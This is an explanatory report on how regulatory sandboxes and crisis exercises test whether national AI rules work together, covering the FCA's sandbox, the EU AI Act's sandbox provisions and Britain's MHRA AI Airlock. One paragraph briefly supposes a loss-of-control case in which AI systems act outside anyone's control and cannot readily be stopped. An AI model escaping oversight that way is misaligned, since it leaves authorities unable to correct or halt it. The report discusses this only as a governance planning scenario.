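# Regulatory sandboxes and crisis exercises as tests of whether national AI rules work together

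## Sandboxes, crisis exercises and the question of whether national rules work together

A regulatory sandbox lets a company develop or test a product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision, with guidance and sometimes relaxed rules. A tabletop exercise is a facilitated discussion in which participants, usually in assigned roles, decide how to respond to an invented crisis as it unfolds. Governments use both to try out their rules and plans for artificial intelligence (AI) before they have to rely on them.

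Most of these trials take place inside one country's legal system, but AI services cross borders, and the rules on either side can differ a great deal. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) describes increasingly fragmented rules that leave companies unsure which to follow. The European Union has a binding AI Act that sorts systems by risk. As of October 2025, the paper found no US federal law or regulation that applied to large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

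Governance interoperability is the ability of authorities under different legal frameworks to recognise the same problem, accept each other's evidence and act together in time. It does not require identical laws. Sandboxes and crisis exercises give authorities a chance to check for it before a real failure.

### How sandboxes spread from finance to AI

The regulatory sandbox is a British idea. According to the UK Government, the Chancellor of the Exchequer asked the Government Chief Scientific Adviser in 2014 for a report on financial technology, and the adviser recommended a sandbox, among other things. The Chancellor took up the proposal in the March 2015 Budget and gave it to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms. In *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025), the legal scholar Deirdre Ahern credits the adviser, Sir Mark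 Walport, with the concept and traces it to clinical trials, in which a limited group of people try a medicine before it goes on general sale.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) kept part of that model. *Regulatory sandbox* (2015), its feasibility report to the Treasury, proposed as one safeguard that firms test only on customers who had given informed consent. The FCA also outlined a trial of automated investment advice, in which a firm would offer the advice to a limited number of customers and a human adviser would review it before any transaction went through.

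Applications to the Financial Conduct Authority's (FCA) regulatory sandbox opened in June 2016, with two six-month test periods a year. Each firm had a case officer at the FCA and a plan for closing the test down safely, and had to write a final report. According to the FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017), 146 firms applied in the first two rounds; the FCA accepted 50, and 41 went on to test. One of them sent money from Britain to South Africa through a digital currency, and every transfer arrived within an hour. Around 90% of the firms that finished testing in the first round were continuing towards a wider launch. This figure is the FCA's own, after one year of the programme, and does not show how the same firms would have fared outside the sandbox. The FCA thought it too early to draw firm conclusions about competition, which the sandbox was meant to promote. Eight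 years later, Ahern found little empirical research on whether sandboxes work, although she cites evidence that investment in financial technology tends to rise where a sandbox opens.

Other countries adopted regulatory sandboxes without waiting for better evidence. More than 70 jurisdictions had them by the early 2020s, according to *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025). AI sandboxes came later, and the Datasphere Initiative's *AI sandboxes and the private sector* (2026) lists 90 of them in 39 countries: 72 national, 11 local and only 7 that involve more than one country. The European Union's AI Act requires every member state to establish or join at least one, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026).

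### Relaxing the rules or explaining them

Sandboxes come in two basic types, and the FCA's toolkit of 2015 had elements of both.

Some of the FCA's tools loosened the rules. A waiver let a firm do something in the test that would otherwise breach an FCA rule. A restricted authorisation, which became the tool the FCA used most, let a new firm start testing after meeting only the requirements needed for its small trial. With individual guidance, the FCA told a firm how it interpreted the existing rules, and a firm that followed this interpretation could be sure the FCA would not take action against it. In a "no enforcement action" letter, the FCA promised not to take action over the test as long as the firm kept to agreed conditions, but customers could still hold the firm liable.

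Later AI sandboxes tend either to relax rules or to offer supervised guidance. The OECD's *Regulatory sandboxes in artificial intelligence* describes the first type, in which participants obtain a waiver from specific legal provisions. The European Union chose the second. Ahern reads the AI Act as still applying inside the sandbox, where a participant that acts in good faith avoids administrative fines under the Act but can still be in breach of it. She suggests that the approaches differ because relaxing rules makes sense while a government is still working out what the rules should be, as in parts of the energy sector, whereas once a new law exists, companies mainly need help understanding how to comply with it.

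Whether a test relaxes the rules also affects how useful its results are abroad. A regulator can waive only its own rules. The Financial Conduct Authority acknowledged this at the outset, since much of British financial law then came from the European Union and the authority could not change it. The conditions in which a product did well under a waiver may therefore not exist in another country. A test under unrelaxed rules avoids that problem, but the guidance behind it is a single authority's interpretation, and another authority may read the same text differently.

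### Tabletop exercises, wargames and drills

Crisis exercises start with a different problem, since nobody knows which AI emergency will come. Governments usually rank risks by likelihood and impact and prepare for those ranked highest. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) argue that this fails for AI because experts' timelines differ by orders of magnitude. They propose rating how well each government capability would hold up in each of a wide range of scenarios. An exercise does something similar with less effort and less precision, usually for one scenario at a time.

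Exercise formats differ in how much the players' choices matter. *Exercise Descriptions*, from the American emergency-management agency FEMA, distinguishes simple tabletop exercises from more advanced ones. In a simple exercise, the scenario stays fixed while the group works through a list of problems. In an advanced one, new messages change the situation during play, and the organisers take the players' decisions into account. Each stage of an advanced exercise, called a turn, starts with new information and ends with decisions. If the players' government has a playbook, they have it in front of them during the exercise. A playbook is a response plan, written before the crisis, that sets out who does what and when.

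The Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) defines a wargame mainly by its players' decisions, which influence later events and are influenced by them. There is often an opposing side, and umpires or rules settle the outcomes. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* distinguishes wargames from exercises by their purpose. Exercise organisers generally look at how well people follow their training and plans, while wargame organisers encourage people to depart from the plan and then show them the consequences.

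In a drill, people carry out the task instead of discussing it. FEMA describes drills as checks on one specific function, usually within a single organisation. A drill would have someone at the health ministry call the cybersecurity agency at three in the morning, whereas a tabletop exercise might establish only that the ministry should make the call.

Organisers use these names loosely. *The Analysis-Led Wargaming Framework*, from the British military's Defence Experimentation and Wargaming Hub, places the formats on a spectrum from facilitated discussion through the tabletop exercise to the full adversarial wargame. Many events with "tabletop" in the title have turns and consequences, so what the players could change is a safer guide to the format than the event's name.

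The usual record of an exercise is an after-action report, which in FEMA's scheme documents strengths, areas for improvement and corrective actions. The best results tend to be specific. In 1905 Major General Grierson ran a five-month wargame of a war between Germany and France. The Admiralty had expected to ship the British Army across the Channel in seven days. In the game it took 34, because there were too few transports, and France had lost by then. The Ministry of Defence credits the result with changes to mobilisation and with joint planning between Britain and Belgium. *A focus on gaming for research*, a brochure for RAND Europe's own gaming work, traces the Washington–Moscow hotline to a 1961 RAND game. Both accounts come from organisations with an interest in promoting games, so the size of the influence is open to doubt. Still, they show that a game can reveal that an ally's troops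 would arrive too late or that two adversaries have no quick way to talk.

The same military handbook describes several limits of wargames. Nobody can reproduce a wargame exactly, because other players would choose differently, and the output is qualitative. A single run can show that something is plausible but never that it is probable, and ill-informed players produce poor insights. FEMA calls games useful for validating plans, while NATO Allied Command Transformation holds that wargames are not validation tools by themselves and yield insights that need further analysis. NATO's caution seems right for claims about how governments would behave. It matters less when players find a gap in a plan, such as a law that gives nobody the power to order a shutdown, because anyone can check the law afterwards.

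### Three questions about interoperability

Writers on AI policy use "interoperability" in several senses. Partnership on AI (2024), a non-profit coalition, separates policy interoperability, meaning well-aligned rules, from institutional interoperability, meaning bodies whose functions fit together well enough to let them cooperate or recognise each other's work. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations' telecommunications agency, includes under the term common definitions and risk categories, and mutual recognition, which is an agreement that a test or approval from one jurisdiction counts in another.

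Rules that look aligned on paper can still require different things. The United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, a session of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, opened with a comparison to electrical plugs: countries keep their own sockets, and travellers carry adapters. A speaker from the technology company Infosys then described how hard it was to build such an adapter by using AI to map one set of rules onto another. He said "transparency" has much the same intent in an international standard and in the EU's AI Act, but the standard requires a model whose workings someone can explain, while the Act requires logs and other evidence. A company could therefore meet one requirement but not the other.

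It is more useful, then, to ask what authorities can do together in a particular case. Three questions cover most of it:

1. Do two authorities recognise the same event as an incident?
2. Does one accept the other's test results?
3. Can they reach each other and act in time?

In an invented example, a company in country A builds an assistant that suggests drug doses to hospital pharmacists. It runs in a data centre in country B, and hospitals in country C use it. After an update, it begins to suggest doses that are too high for children, and two patients fall ill. The health regulator in C declares an emergency. The AI authority in A has a complaint about a product that harmed nobody on its territory, and is unsure whether its law covers this. The cybersecurity agency in B sees servers running normally, and the three authorities have not yet agreed that there is an incident.

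The company then produces a report from A's sandbox showing that the assistant passed its tests. Officials in C have to decide whether to rely on it, knowing that the tests used patient records from A and an earlier version of the software. It is now Friday evening, and they also want the service off tonight. The data centre in B could shut it down, but C's officials do not know who in B can give the order.

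How authorities can stop the faulty assistant also depends on the model it runs on. If the assistant uses a frontier model (a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time) over the internet, the model's developer can cut off access, though that developer may be in a fourth country. The developer of an open-weight model cannot withdraw it, because anyone can download and run its trained parameters. Hospitals with their own copies could keep using the faulty assistant after every authority had agreed to stop it. The most extreme case is loss of control, in which AI systems act outside anyone's control and cannot readily be stopped. There may then be no operator to contact, and authorities in several countries would have to find and shut down the systems themselves.

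Sandboxes are mainly relevant to whether one authority accepts another's test results. A sandbox produces evidence about a particular system, such as a test plan, results and an exit report. The Datasphere Initiative found that products from sandboxes often struggle to reach real-world use, particularly when they move to another jurisdiction, and it recommends cross-border recognition or, failing that, common methods of evaluation. Ahern warns that differences between national sandboxes could lead to sandbox arbitrage, in which a company picks the one with the least demanding supervision. Companies would be more tempted to do this if every country had to honour the result.

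Exercises mainly test the other two matters. Players have to decide whether an event counts as an incident, often with poor information, and then work out whom to contact under the scenario's time pressure. A sandbox seldom requires this because its tests follow an agreed plan. The division is not strict. An exercise designer can give players a foreign laboratory's analysis and see whether they trust it, and two regulators running a joint sandbox would soon find out if they define a serious fault differently.

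Most sandboxes and exercises, though, had some other purpose. The FCA set up its sandbox to increase competition in finance. Other sandboxes exist to help companies comply with a new law, and many exercises exist to train one government's staff or test its own plan. Findings about interoperability are therefore often by-products, such as when a company complains that it must repeat its tests abroad or a player notices that the contact list includes nobody in other countries. Such remarks are decent evidence of a problem because nobody was looking for one, but their absence is much weaker evidence that national rules work together. For example, if the organisers of a national exercise play the foreign governments themselves, they answer the calls abroad, so the exercise can't show whether those calls would go through in a real crisis.

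## The European Union's AI sandboxes

The AI Act is a single law for the 27 member states of the European Union (EU), but national authorities do most of the enforcement and run the regulatory sandboxes. Every member state must set up a sandbox or join one, so as many as 27 authorities will explain the same text to companies and supervise tests under it. This should be an easy case for governance interoperability, because the authorities share a statute, a top court and a coordinating office in Brussels. If authorities in one member state give little weight to a test run in another, countries with different laws are unlikely to accept each other's tests.

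The sandboxes are mainly for high-risk AI systems, the Act's category for uses such as hiring and credit scoring and for AI in products such as medical devices. Before such a system goes on sale, its provider (the company that develops it, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name) must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, human oversight and cybersecurity. The EU took the method from product-safety law, as Ahern explains, so no public authority approves each system in advance. The provider works through the requirements, usually with the help of technical standards, then signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark, which also appears on toys and kettles.

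The requirements are broad, and a small company may not know what they mean for its product. Suppose a firm in Lisbon with 15 employees has a program that ranks job applicants and wants to sell it in Portugal, Spain and Germany. The firm has to guard against bias in its data but does not know how much testing is enough. In a sandbox, it could ask a regulator before the launch.

### A later deadline and an optional EU sandbox

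Member states originally had until 2 August 2026 to open their sandboxes. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments meant to simplify the Act, moved the deadline to 2 August 2027 by amending Article 57, available in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter VI*. The package was published on 24 July 2026 as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026).

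The same package postponed the rules for high-risk AI. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which contains the agreed text, attributes the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. The rules for uses such as hiring now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

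This order suits companies better than the old one, under which a sandbox could have opened on the day the rules for uses such as hiring took effect. It still leaves little time for testing, because the Commission's draft procedures give an authority three months to answer an application. If Portugal opened its sandbox on the last permitted day and the Lisbon firm applied the same day, the firm might start testing in early November 2027, a month before it had to comply.

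A member state can meet its obligation by setting up a sandbox alone or with other states, or by joining an existing one that gives its companies equivalent coverage. It can also add regional or local sandboxes. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, may open one for those institutions.

The Digital Omnibus also allows the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that helps supervise the Act, to open a sandbox at EU level. According to the law firm CMS, the Commission had proposed that the AI Office would operate the sandbox from 2028. The adopted text provides only that the office "may establish" one and sets no date.

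An EU-level sandbox would admit the systems that the AI Office itself supervises. These are mainly AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines, and systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, such as a chatbot from the company that trained its model. Exceptions include AI in regulated products and in critical infrastructure. The Lisbon firm would stay with a national authority if it had built its program on another company's model. If it had trained its own general-purpose model, it would come under the AI Office and have no obvious sandbox to apply to until the AI Office opened one. This gap is odd because small companies are to have priority in the EU-level sandbox.

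### From the application to the test

The Act outlines the procedure, and the Commission sets the details in an implementing act, a regulation it adopts under powers in the Act. It published its draft *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025) in December 2025 and, according to the European Commission's *Regulatory Sandboxes*, took comments until 13 January 2026. The final version is Regulation 2026/2487 of 10 November 2026. Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026), an entry in a Norwegian database of EU law, includes the regulation's recitals, the introductory paragraphs in which EU lawmakers give their reasons for the binding articles that follow.

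A company starts by applying. Under the draft, any provider could apply to a sandbox as long as its system was not yet on the market or was about to change substantially. The authority would then weigh the following:

- whether the company needs a sandbox because of a specific regulatory or practical difficulty
- how much regulators would learn from the case
- the benefit to the public
- the maturity and economic viability of the project
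- how innovative the system is

An unsuccessful applicant could appeal under national law. Small companies take part for free, apart from exceptional costs, while larger ones may have to pay. According to newmoney's *ΕΕ*, a Greek news report on the adopted act, a company from outside the EU must also pay and appoint a representative in the EU who takes responsibility in writing.

Next, the company and the authority agree on a sandbox plan. The draft required an end date, the aims of the project, the legal requirements it would examine and a procedure for dealing with serious incidents. It set no standard length, since the time needed depends on the system and on the authority's staff. For the Lisbon firm, the plan might cover only the rules on data quality and human oversight, and leave cybersecurity to the firm. An authority in another country will later need to know which requirements the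 Spanish or Portuguese officials examined.

During the project, the authority gives guidance, supervises the tests and looks for risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. If the system uses personal data, the data protection authority has to take part. Other regulators join when the project falls within their field. A project can therefore involve several authorities from one country before any foreign one takes part.

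Companies often hold useful personal data that they collected for another purpose. Article 59 permits a company to reuse such data in the sandbox to develop systems that serve a substantial public interest, in fields such as public health, energy and transport. A program for ranking job applicants would probably not qualify. The company may use the personal data only if anonymous or synthetic data would be insufficient, and it must keep them in a separate, protected environment and delete them afterwards.

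### Testing on real people

The company may also test its system in real conditions, for example by letting three employers use the ranking program for actual vacancies. Inside a sandbox, the test plan is now part of the sandbox plan, and the authority must agree on the safeguards with the company.

A company can run such a test without joining a sandbox. Under Article 60, it needs approval from the market surveillance authority in the country where the test takes place, which is the body that polices products on sale. The test may normally last up to six months and can be extended once for another six. The people affected must generally give informed consent and can withdraw at any time, and the company must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. If the Lisbon firm tested its program on vacancies in Portugal, Spain and Germany, it would need approval from three authorities.

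The Digital Omnibus widened this route. Article 60 originally covered only the sensitive uses on the Act's own list, such as hiring, but now also covers AI in many regulated products, including medical devices. A new Article 60a lets each member state decide whether to allow these tests for vehicles, aircraft and some other products, which have their own EU safety laws. A state that allows them must first adopt a framework, alone or with other states, and notify the Commission.

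Article 60a therefore allows a difference between national rules that no sandbox can remove. A maker of self-driving lorries could have permission to test on one side of a border and no procedure for applying on the other. Only states that choose to adopt a framework must remove practical obstacles to the tests, including obstacles to using public infrastructure.

### What an exit report is worth

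At the end of a project, the authority writes an exit report on what the company did, what resulted and what both sides learned. If the company asks, the authority also gives it written proof of the activities it completed successfully. The company may use both documents to help show that its system complies with the Act.

These documents, which include exit reports, have modest legal force. Market surveillance authorities and notified bodies (independent organisations that certify products) must take them "positively into account" and use them to speed up conformity assessment "to a reasonable extent". The Commission says in the recitals to its implementing act that leaving a sandbox is not an approval to sell the system. It also does not give the system a presumption of conformity. A company gets that presumption by following an official European standard, and authorities must then treat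 its system as compliant on the points the standard covers unless there is evidence against it.

Ahern counts the missing presumption among the reasons companies may stay away, along with worries about confidentiality and the sandbox's inability to relax any rules. A company can go straight to the standards and the conformity assessment instead. The promise of a faster assessment is worth even less to the Lisbon firm than it sounds, because providers of hiring software carry out the assessment themselves. The report would be more useful to the firm if an authority later opened an investigation, or if a cautious customer wanted evidence that a regulator had looked at the program.

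These limits also apply in other countries. Article 58 requires the Commission to ensure that member states recognise participation in each other's sandboxes and give it the same legal effects. The Commission names this form of mutual recognition as one purpose of the implementing act. But the report that states recognise does not bind even the authority that wrote it. When the Lisbon firm leaves a Spanish sandbox, the German authority must read the firm's report as favourably as a German one, though it can still decide that the program breaks the law.

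An authority in another country may also have trouble getting the report. The Commission and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, where member states sit, may see an exit report only if the company agrees, and both the company and the authority running the sandbox must agree before it is published. These rules protect trade secrets and make it easier for companies to be frank with a regulator. They also mean that companies will share good reports and may withhold less flattering ones. An authority that sees only the reports companies volunteer should be careful about judging another country's sandbox by them.

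Language is a smaller, practical obstacle. Any report an authority publishes must be in an official EU language, and the Commission suggests that authorities include one that many foreign companies understand. A report only in Portuguese would meet the requirement but would not help many officials in Berlin.

### Fines, damage and the power to stop a test

A company that keeps to its plan and the terms of participation, and follows the authority's guidance in good faith, will not face administrative fines for breaches of the AI Act. The protection extends to other laws, such as data protection law, only where the authority responsible for that law actively took part in the supervision and gave guidance on it. The Lisbon firm therefore has no protection from a data protection fine if the data protection authority never attended its meetings.

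This protection covers fines from "the authorities" in general, not only from the one that gave the advice. On a natural reading, a German authority could not fine the Lisbon firm for following Spanish guidance, even if the German officials thought the guidance was wrong. Immunity from fines would then carry over to other countries more easily than the test results do. The German officials could still order changes to the program, since the protection covers only fines. A court might read the provision more narrowly, and the article does not specify whether the protection continues once the company has left the sandbox.

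Firms have no such protection from claims for damage. If the program wrongly rejects an applicant during a test, and the applicant has a claim under EU or national law, the firm has to pay. Liability law is partly national, so two firms running identical tests in different countries could face different claims for the same mistake.

The authority keeps its ordinary powers throughout. When a test reveals a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the company must reduce it. If no effective remedy exists, the authority can suspend the test or end the company's participation, temporarily or permanently, and must inform the AI Office. Newmoney reports that under the adopted act the authority must send this notice without undue delay and include its reasons.

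Article 57 does not require the authority to tell its counterparts in other member states about a suspension. The authority must publish an annual report that covers incidents and send it to the AI Office and the Board, but the report could come many months later. Suppose the Lisbon firm had a pilot running in Germany under Article 60 when the Spanish authority stopped its sandbox test. The German authority would depend on the AI Office or the firm to pass on the warning. The Act's separate rules on serious incidents might fill the gap in some cases, but a suspension over a risk that has not yet hurt anyone may not count as an incident.

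### How far the common procedures go

The Commission says a main reason for its implementing act is to avoid fragmentation, and the final version is stricter about this than the draft. Under the draft recitals, authorities were to "take into account" the Board's templates and guidance. Under the final recitals, they should apply them and may adjust a template only where strictly necessary and justified. If authorities in Portugal and Spain used the same template, a reader in Germany could at least find the section on data quality in both countries' documents.

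The final text still leaves national authorities considerable discretion. They may consider their own capacity when deciding how many companies to accept, favour certain sectors for a period, and add reasonable and proportionate selection criteria that reflect national priorities. A common template also does little to solve the harder problem of inconsistent advice, since two authorities can give companies opposite advice on human oversight and still fill in the same section of the template.

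Joint sandboxes come closer to solving that problem, because officials from different countries have to agree on an answer before they give it. The Commission encourages joint sandboxes but does not require them, and it suggests that the authorities sign a memorandum of understanding. Each authority that joins one gives up some control over its own interpretation. Cross-border sandboxes are still rare worldwide.

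The member states have since agreed on a broader, non-binding recommendation that covers regulatory sandboxes of every kind. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, interprets the Commission's proposal of 9 September 2026 for the recommendation as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. The Council of the EU announced the agreement on 4 December 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators*. The recommendation encourages cross-border sandboxes, with agreements on how the authorities will divide responsibility and which legal arrangements will apply.

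These general sandboxes can include temporary exemptions from legal requirements, which the AI Act's sandboxes cannot offer. A company with an AI-controlled delivery robot might want both an exemption from a traffic rule and guidance on the AI Act. The two kinds of sandbox remain legally separate, and it would be up to the authorities to coordinate them.

### Spain's pilot and the other 26 countries

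Spain started its sandbox before the AI Act required it to. The legal basis was Royal Decree 817/2023, which was issued in November 2023, before the Act was final, and could last at most 36 months. The sandbox opened in 2025 and took in 12 high-risk systems, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service. In December 2025 the Spanish supervisory agency, AESIA, published guidelines on complying with the Act, based on this first experience.

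The guidelines are the pilot's most useful product so far. They can reach the thousands of companies that never apply, whereas the sandbox directly helps only the 12 companies in it, a small number for a country of Spain's size. Publishing the guidelines also lets other authorities agree or disagree with specific advice, which is harder when advice is given only in confidential meetings.

Fragmentation can start without anyone intending it. AESIA published its guidelines in the same month as the Commission's first draft of the common procedures, about 11 months before the final version. Authorities that were slower to start may well borrow from the Spanish guidelines, and Spain's reading of the Act could then become the usual one. That would produce consistency, but without any joint decision that the reading was correct. If a larger country later published different advice, companies that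 had followed the Spanish guidelines would have to choose between the two.

Like the FCA's early results, the pilot provides little evidence about whether the sandbox itself made the difference. The pilot also could not test the value of an exit report, because the rules that make conformity assessment compulsory for high-risk systems do not start until December 2027. No authority elsewhere in the EU has yet had to decide, in such an assessment, how much weight to give a Spanish report.

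The other countries were well behind. In Ahern's survey, as the European Parliamentary Research Service summarised it, Spain was the only member state with a working AI sandbox in mid-2025. Five more were actively setting one up, four had declared that they would, and 16 had not announced any plans. (These figures add up to 26, so one country is missing from the summary.)

The survey is too old to show how many sandboxes are working in December 2026. Some of the five may well have opened since, but the extra year has removed the pressure on the 16, and the Commission's final procedures are less than a month old. The AI Office must keep a public list of planned and existing sandboxes, which should eventually make such surveys unnecessary, but the list would not show how many companies each authority has the staff to supervise.

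### Would companies shop around?

Ahern argues that sandboxes could lead to fragmented application of the Act. The Act applies to almost every sector and consists largely of broad principles, so someone has to decide what they mean for a given product. In a sandbox, a national official decides. Because countries differ in expertise, funding and sandbox design, their officials will sometimes answer the same question differently. The same text could then have different meanings in Madrid and Warsaw.

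Sandbox arbitrage also requires that companies can choose between sandboxes and that some authority has a reason to be lenient. Ahern notes that governments open sandboxes early partly to attract AI businesses and give their own companies a head start. An authority under that pressure may not want a reputation for being difficult. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service, authorities may also supervise less closely because they have fewer resources.

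The rules do little to stop a company from choosing its sandbox. The draft procedures opened the sandboxes to any interested provider, and the final recitals state that any provider within the scope of the Act should be able to apply if it meets the conditions. Neither text confines a company to its home country. The Lisbon firm could compare Spain, Portugal and any other open sandbox and apply where it expected the easiest questions. Member states would then have to recognise its participation, and on the broad reading of the protection from fines, lenient advice from one country would protect the firm in others too.

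Arbitrage is limited because firms gain little from it. An AI Act sandbox offers no waivers, and its exit report does not oblige another authority to accept the system. If the Lisbon firm picked a sandbox that did not examine bias closely, it would still have to complete its own conformity assessment, and the German authority could still find the bias and order the program off the market. A demanding sandbox might serve the firm better, because it would find the fault early, when it would cost less to fix.

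The EU could make its sandboxes more attractive by giving exit reports more force, for example a presumption of conformity on the points that the authority had examined. This would ease Ahern's worry that companies may not bother to apply, but it would add to her worry about arbitrage, since a lenient report from one country would bind the other 26. The present rules avoid that arbitrage largely by accepting the risk that companies won't apply. Stronger reports would be safe only if authorities had good grounds to trust each other's supervision, and the existing checks on this are fairly weak. Authorities have to coordinate through the Board and publish annual reports, and the Commission and the Board are to evaluate the sandboxes, but outsiders have no automatic right to read the exit reports.

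Ahern wants stronger EU leadership in coordinating the national sandboxes, but she does not conclude that a central one should replace them. The Commission's implementing act, adopted 11 months after her article appeared, provides some of this leadership through common criteria and templates. The act addresses the objection about differing procedures better than the one about differing interpretations. Her comparison with finance also suggests that the AI sandboxes start from a better position. She knew of 19 member states with financial sandboxes in 2024. None of these sandboxes operated under a common EU framework, and many had no basis in statute.

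There is no documented case of sandbox arbitrage under the AI Act. That is weak evidence that it will not happen, because companies have barely had the opportunity. When Ahern did her survey, only one sandbox was working, so companies had no alternative to choose. Both she and the European Parliamentary Research Service present arbitrage as a risk rather than something they have seen.

Companies seeking lenient supervision will be hard to identify even when there are many sandboxes. A Lisbon firm that applies in Spain may want softer supervision, or it may want officials who have already worked through 12 high-risk systems. A better sign would be a company that took a system to a second authority after the first had turned it down or criticised it. Fragmentation is easier to check and doesn't require waiting for companies to move. The European Artificial Intelligence Board could send the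 same invented case to every authority with a working sandbox and compare the guidance each would give.

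## National sandboxes in the United Kingdom and the United States

Britain's medicines regulator and the state of Utah both supervise companies' trials of medical AI. The British regulator keeps its rules in force and uses the trials to find where they are unclear or incomplete. Utah agrees not to enforce some of its rules for a time, so that a company can do something the law would otherwise forbid. The British government is now seeking similar powers to Utah's for the whole economy.

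### The first four products in Britain's AI Airlock

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) opened the AI Airlock in spring 2024 for software that counts as a medical device. According to MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025), about 40 organisations applied in a two-week window. MHRA chose five. One became insolvent, and the other four finished in March 2025. Each had a case manager at MHRA and drew up a test plan with the agency. MHRA also held workshops with doctors, other regulators and the Approved Bodies, which certify medical devices in Great Britain. The companies got no waivers, and MHRA said at the outset that selection did not mean approval.

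Philips brought AutoImpression, a program that drafts the summary at the end of a radiologist's report, to the sandbox. Testing it requires a wide range of cases, and real records may contain too few unusual ones, so Philips had a large language model write 4,000 synthetic radiology reports. The regulatory questions were whether synthetic reports can count as evidence and whether a second language model can do the checking, since nobody has time to read them all. Two radiologists reviewed the second model's scores for 70 summaries. They agreed with its accuracy scores 75% of the time and its completeness scores 65%. The second model also gave higher scores to summaries that contained recommendations, including inappropriate ones.

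MHRA found that British device law does not settle whether synthetic data can help show compliance, and that there was no guidance on validating synthetic text. MHRA acknowledges that the experiment had a serious flaw, because the hospital records the test was based on were also among the model's training data. No one assessed whether AutoImpression's summaries were clinically correct.

AutoMedica's SmartGuideline answers doctors' questions from official British clinical guidelines. It looks up the relevant passage first and bases its answer on that, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The tests examined whether this design controls hallucinations, the plausible but false statements that language models sometimes produce. In the final test, people checked 436 answers from each of SmartGuideline and ChatGPT-4o, and found no hallucinations in SmartGuideline's answers and 23 in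 ChatGPT-4o's. That is a good result, though a tool that hallucinated once in 150 answers on average would still have about a one in 20 chance of giving 436 answers without a hallucination.

An early version of SmartGuideline had achieved the same clean score partly by not answering 8.5% of questions. The later version cut this to 1.1%, but some of the remaining failures depended on how the question was worded. It could list the signs that a patient with a venous leg ulcer needs a referral, but gave no answer when asked for the "referral criteria". The company scored unanswered questions as low risk because they give a doctor no false information to act on. More broadly, the MHRA found that the standards for managing risk in medical devices were not written for software that may hallucinate or answer the same question differently on different days.

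OncoFlow prepares cancer cases for the meetings at which hospital specialists choose a treatment. It extracts the facts from medical reports and matches them to treatment guidelines. The company used 12,000 anonymised reports from Barts Health, a London hospital group, to test whether simpler software would be easier to explain but worse at the job. Rule-based software did badly, while the best language model extracted the relevant facts with up to 90% accuracy. Of 16 clinicians surveyed, 12 rated understanding the AI's reasoning as extremely important. British device regulations do not mention explainability, and the standards that do mention it do not specify what a doctor, a patient or a regulator should be able to understand.

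The fourth product, FAMOS from Newton's Tree, monitors other companies' AI after hospitals have installed it. The company tried it with chest X-ray software in Leeds and Glasgow. Readers in Glasgow agreed with the AI increasingly often during the trial, while agreement in Leeds stayed fairly stable. This may be automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's answer without checking it. The Glasgow readers were four trainees who sometimes worked at night, while Leeds had three radiographers with over ten years' experience and one trainee, all working office hours. With only four readers at each site, one person could account for much of the trend, and the analysis was unfinished when MHRA published it.

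FAMOS revealed the most practical gap found in the pilot. Device rules mostly require action after an incident, and there is little guidance on how large a trend must be before someone should act on it. The workshop participants were also unsure who should act. A dashboard could show the hospital, the manufacturer and the regulator the same worrying trend, and each might assume that another was dealing with it.

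MHRA called anything that could be improved a "gap", from loose wording to matters the law did not cover. Its staff and the companies listed 30 to 40 relevant documents for each project but read only five to ten closely, so they may have missed rules that already covered a point. MHRA did not see the test datasets or the products' technical files, so the test results are largely the companies' own. It considered this lack of access reasonable because the aim was to examine the rules.

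### Seven more products and a moving target

For the second phase, the MHRA received 51 applications and chose seven products in three groups, so that several companies would work on the same problem. Its *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) sets out the questions.

| Product | What it does | Main regulatory question |
|---|---|---|
| TORTUS | Listens to consultations and writes the notes | When does note-taking become advice on treatment? |
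| Nu and Aegis (Numan) | Chat and monitoring for weight loss | When does a wellness product become a medical device? |
| Safe Summarisation (NHS England) | Drafts hospital discharge summaries | How can the NHS monitor the tool and update it safely? |
| Eye2Gene | Helps detect genetic eye disease | How does anyone monitor performance when patients are few? |
| DeepX AI | Sorts skin lesions by cancer risk | How can monitoring find and correct bias between skin tones? |
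| PANProfiler Colorectal | Analyses slides of bowel tissue | Which measures of accuracy should count? |
| Octopath | Looks for cancer in tissue slides | How should a regulator evaluate and update such software? |

TORTUS, Safe Summarisation and PANProfiler went through tests as well as workshops. The other four took part only in workshops, so MHRA's reporting on them is mostly expert discussion of the companies' own evidence. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* states that the agency helped frame the questions and advised on methods, but the companies ran every test and analysis.

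A program that only records a consultation faces lighter regulation than one that suggests a diagnosis. In the TORTUS test, about 39% of real-world notes showed signs of going beyond the product's stated purpose without active safeguards, and about 20% did with them. One safeguard, which removes invented content, worked both in the laboratory and in real conditions. Another, meant to stop users from manipulating the model, worked well in the laboratory but made no significant difference in real conditions, because doctors were not trying to manipulate it. A regulator that had seen only the laboratory results would have overestimated that safeguard's effect in practice.

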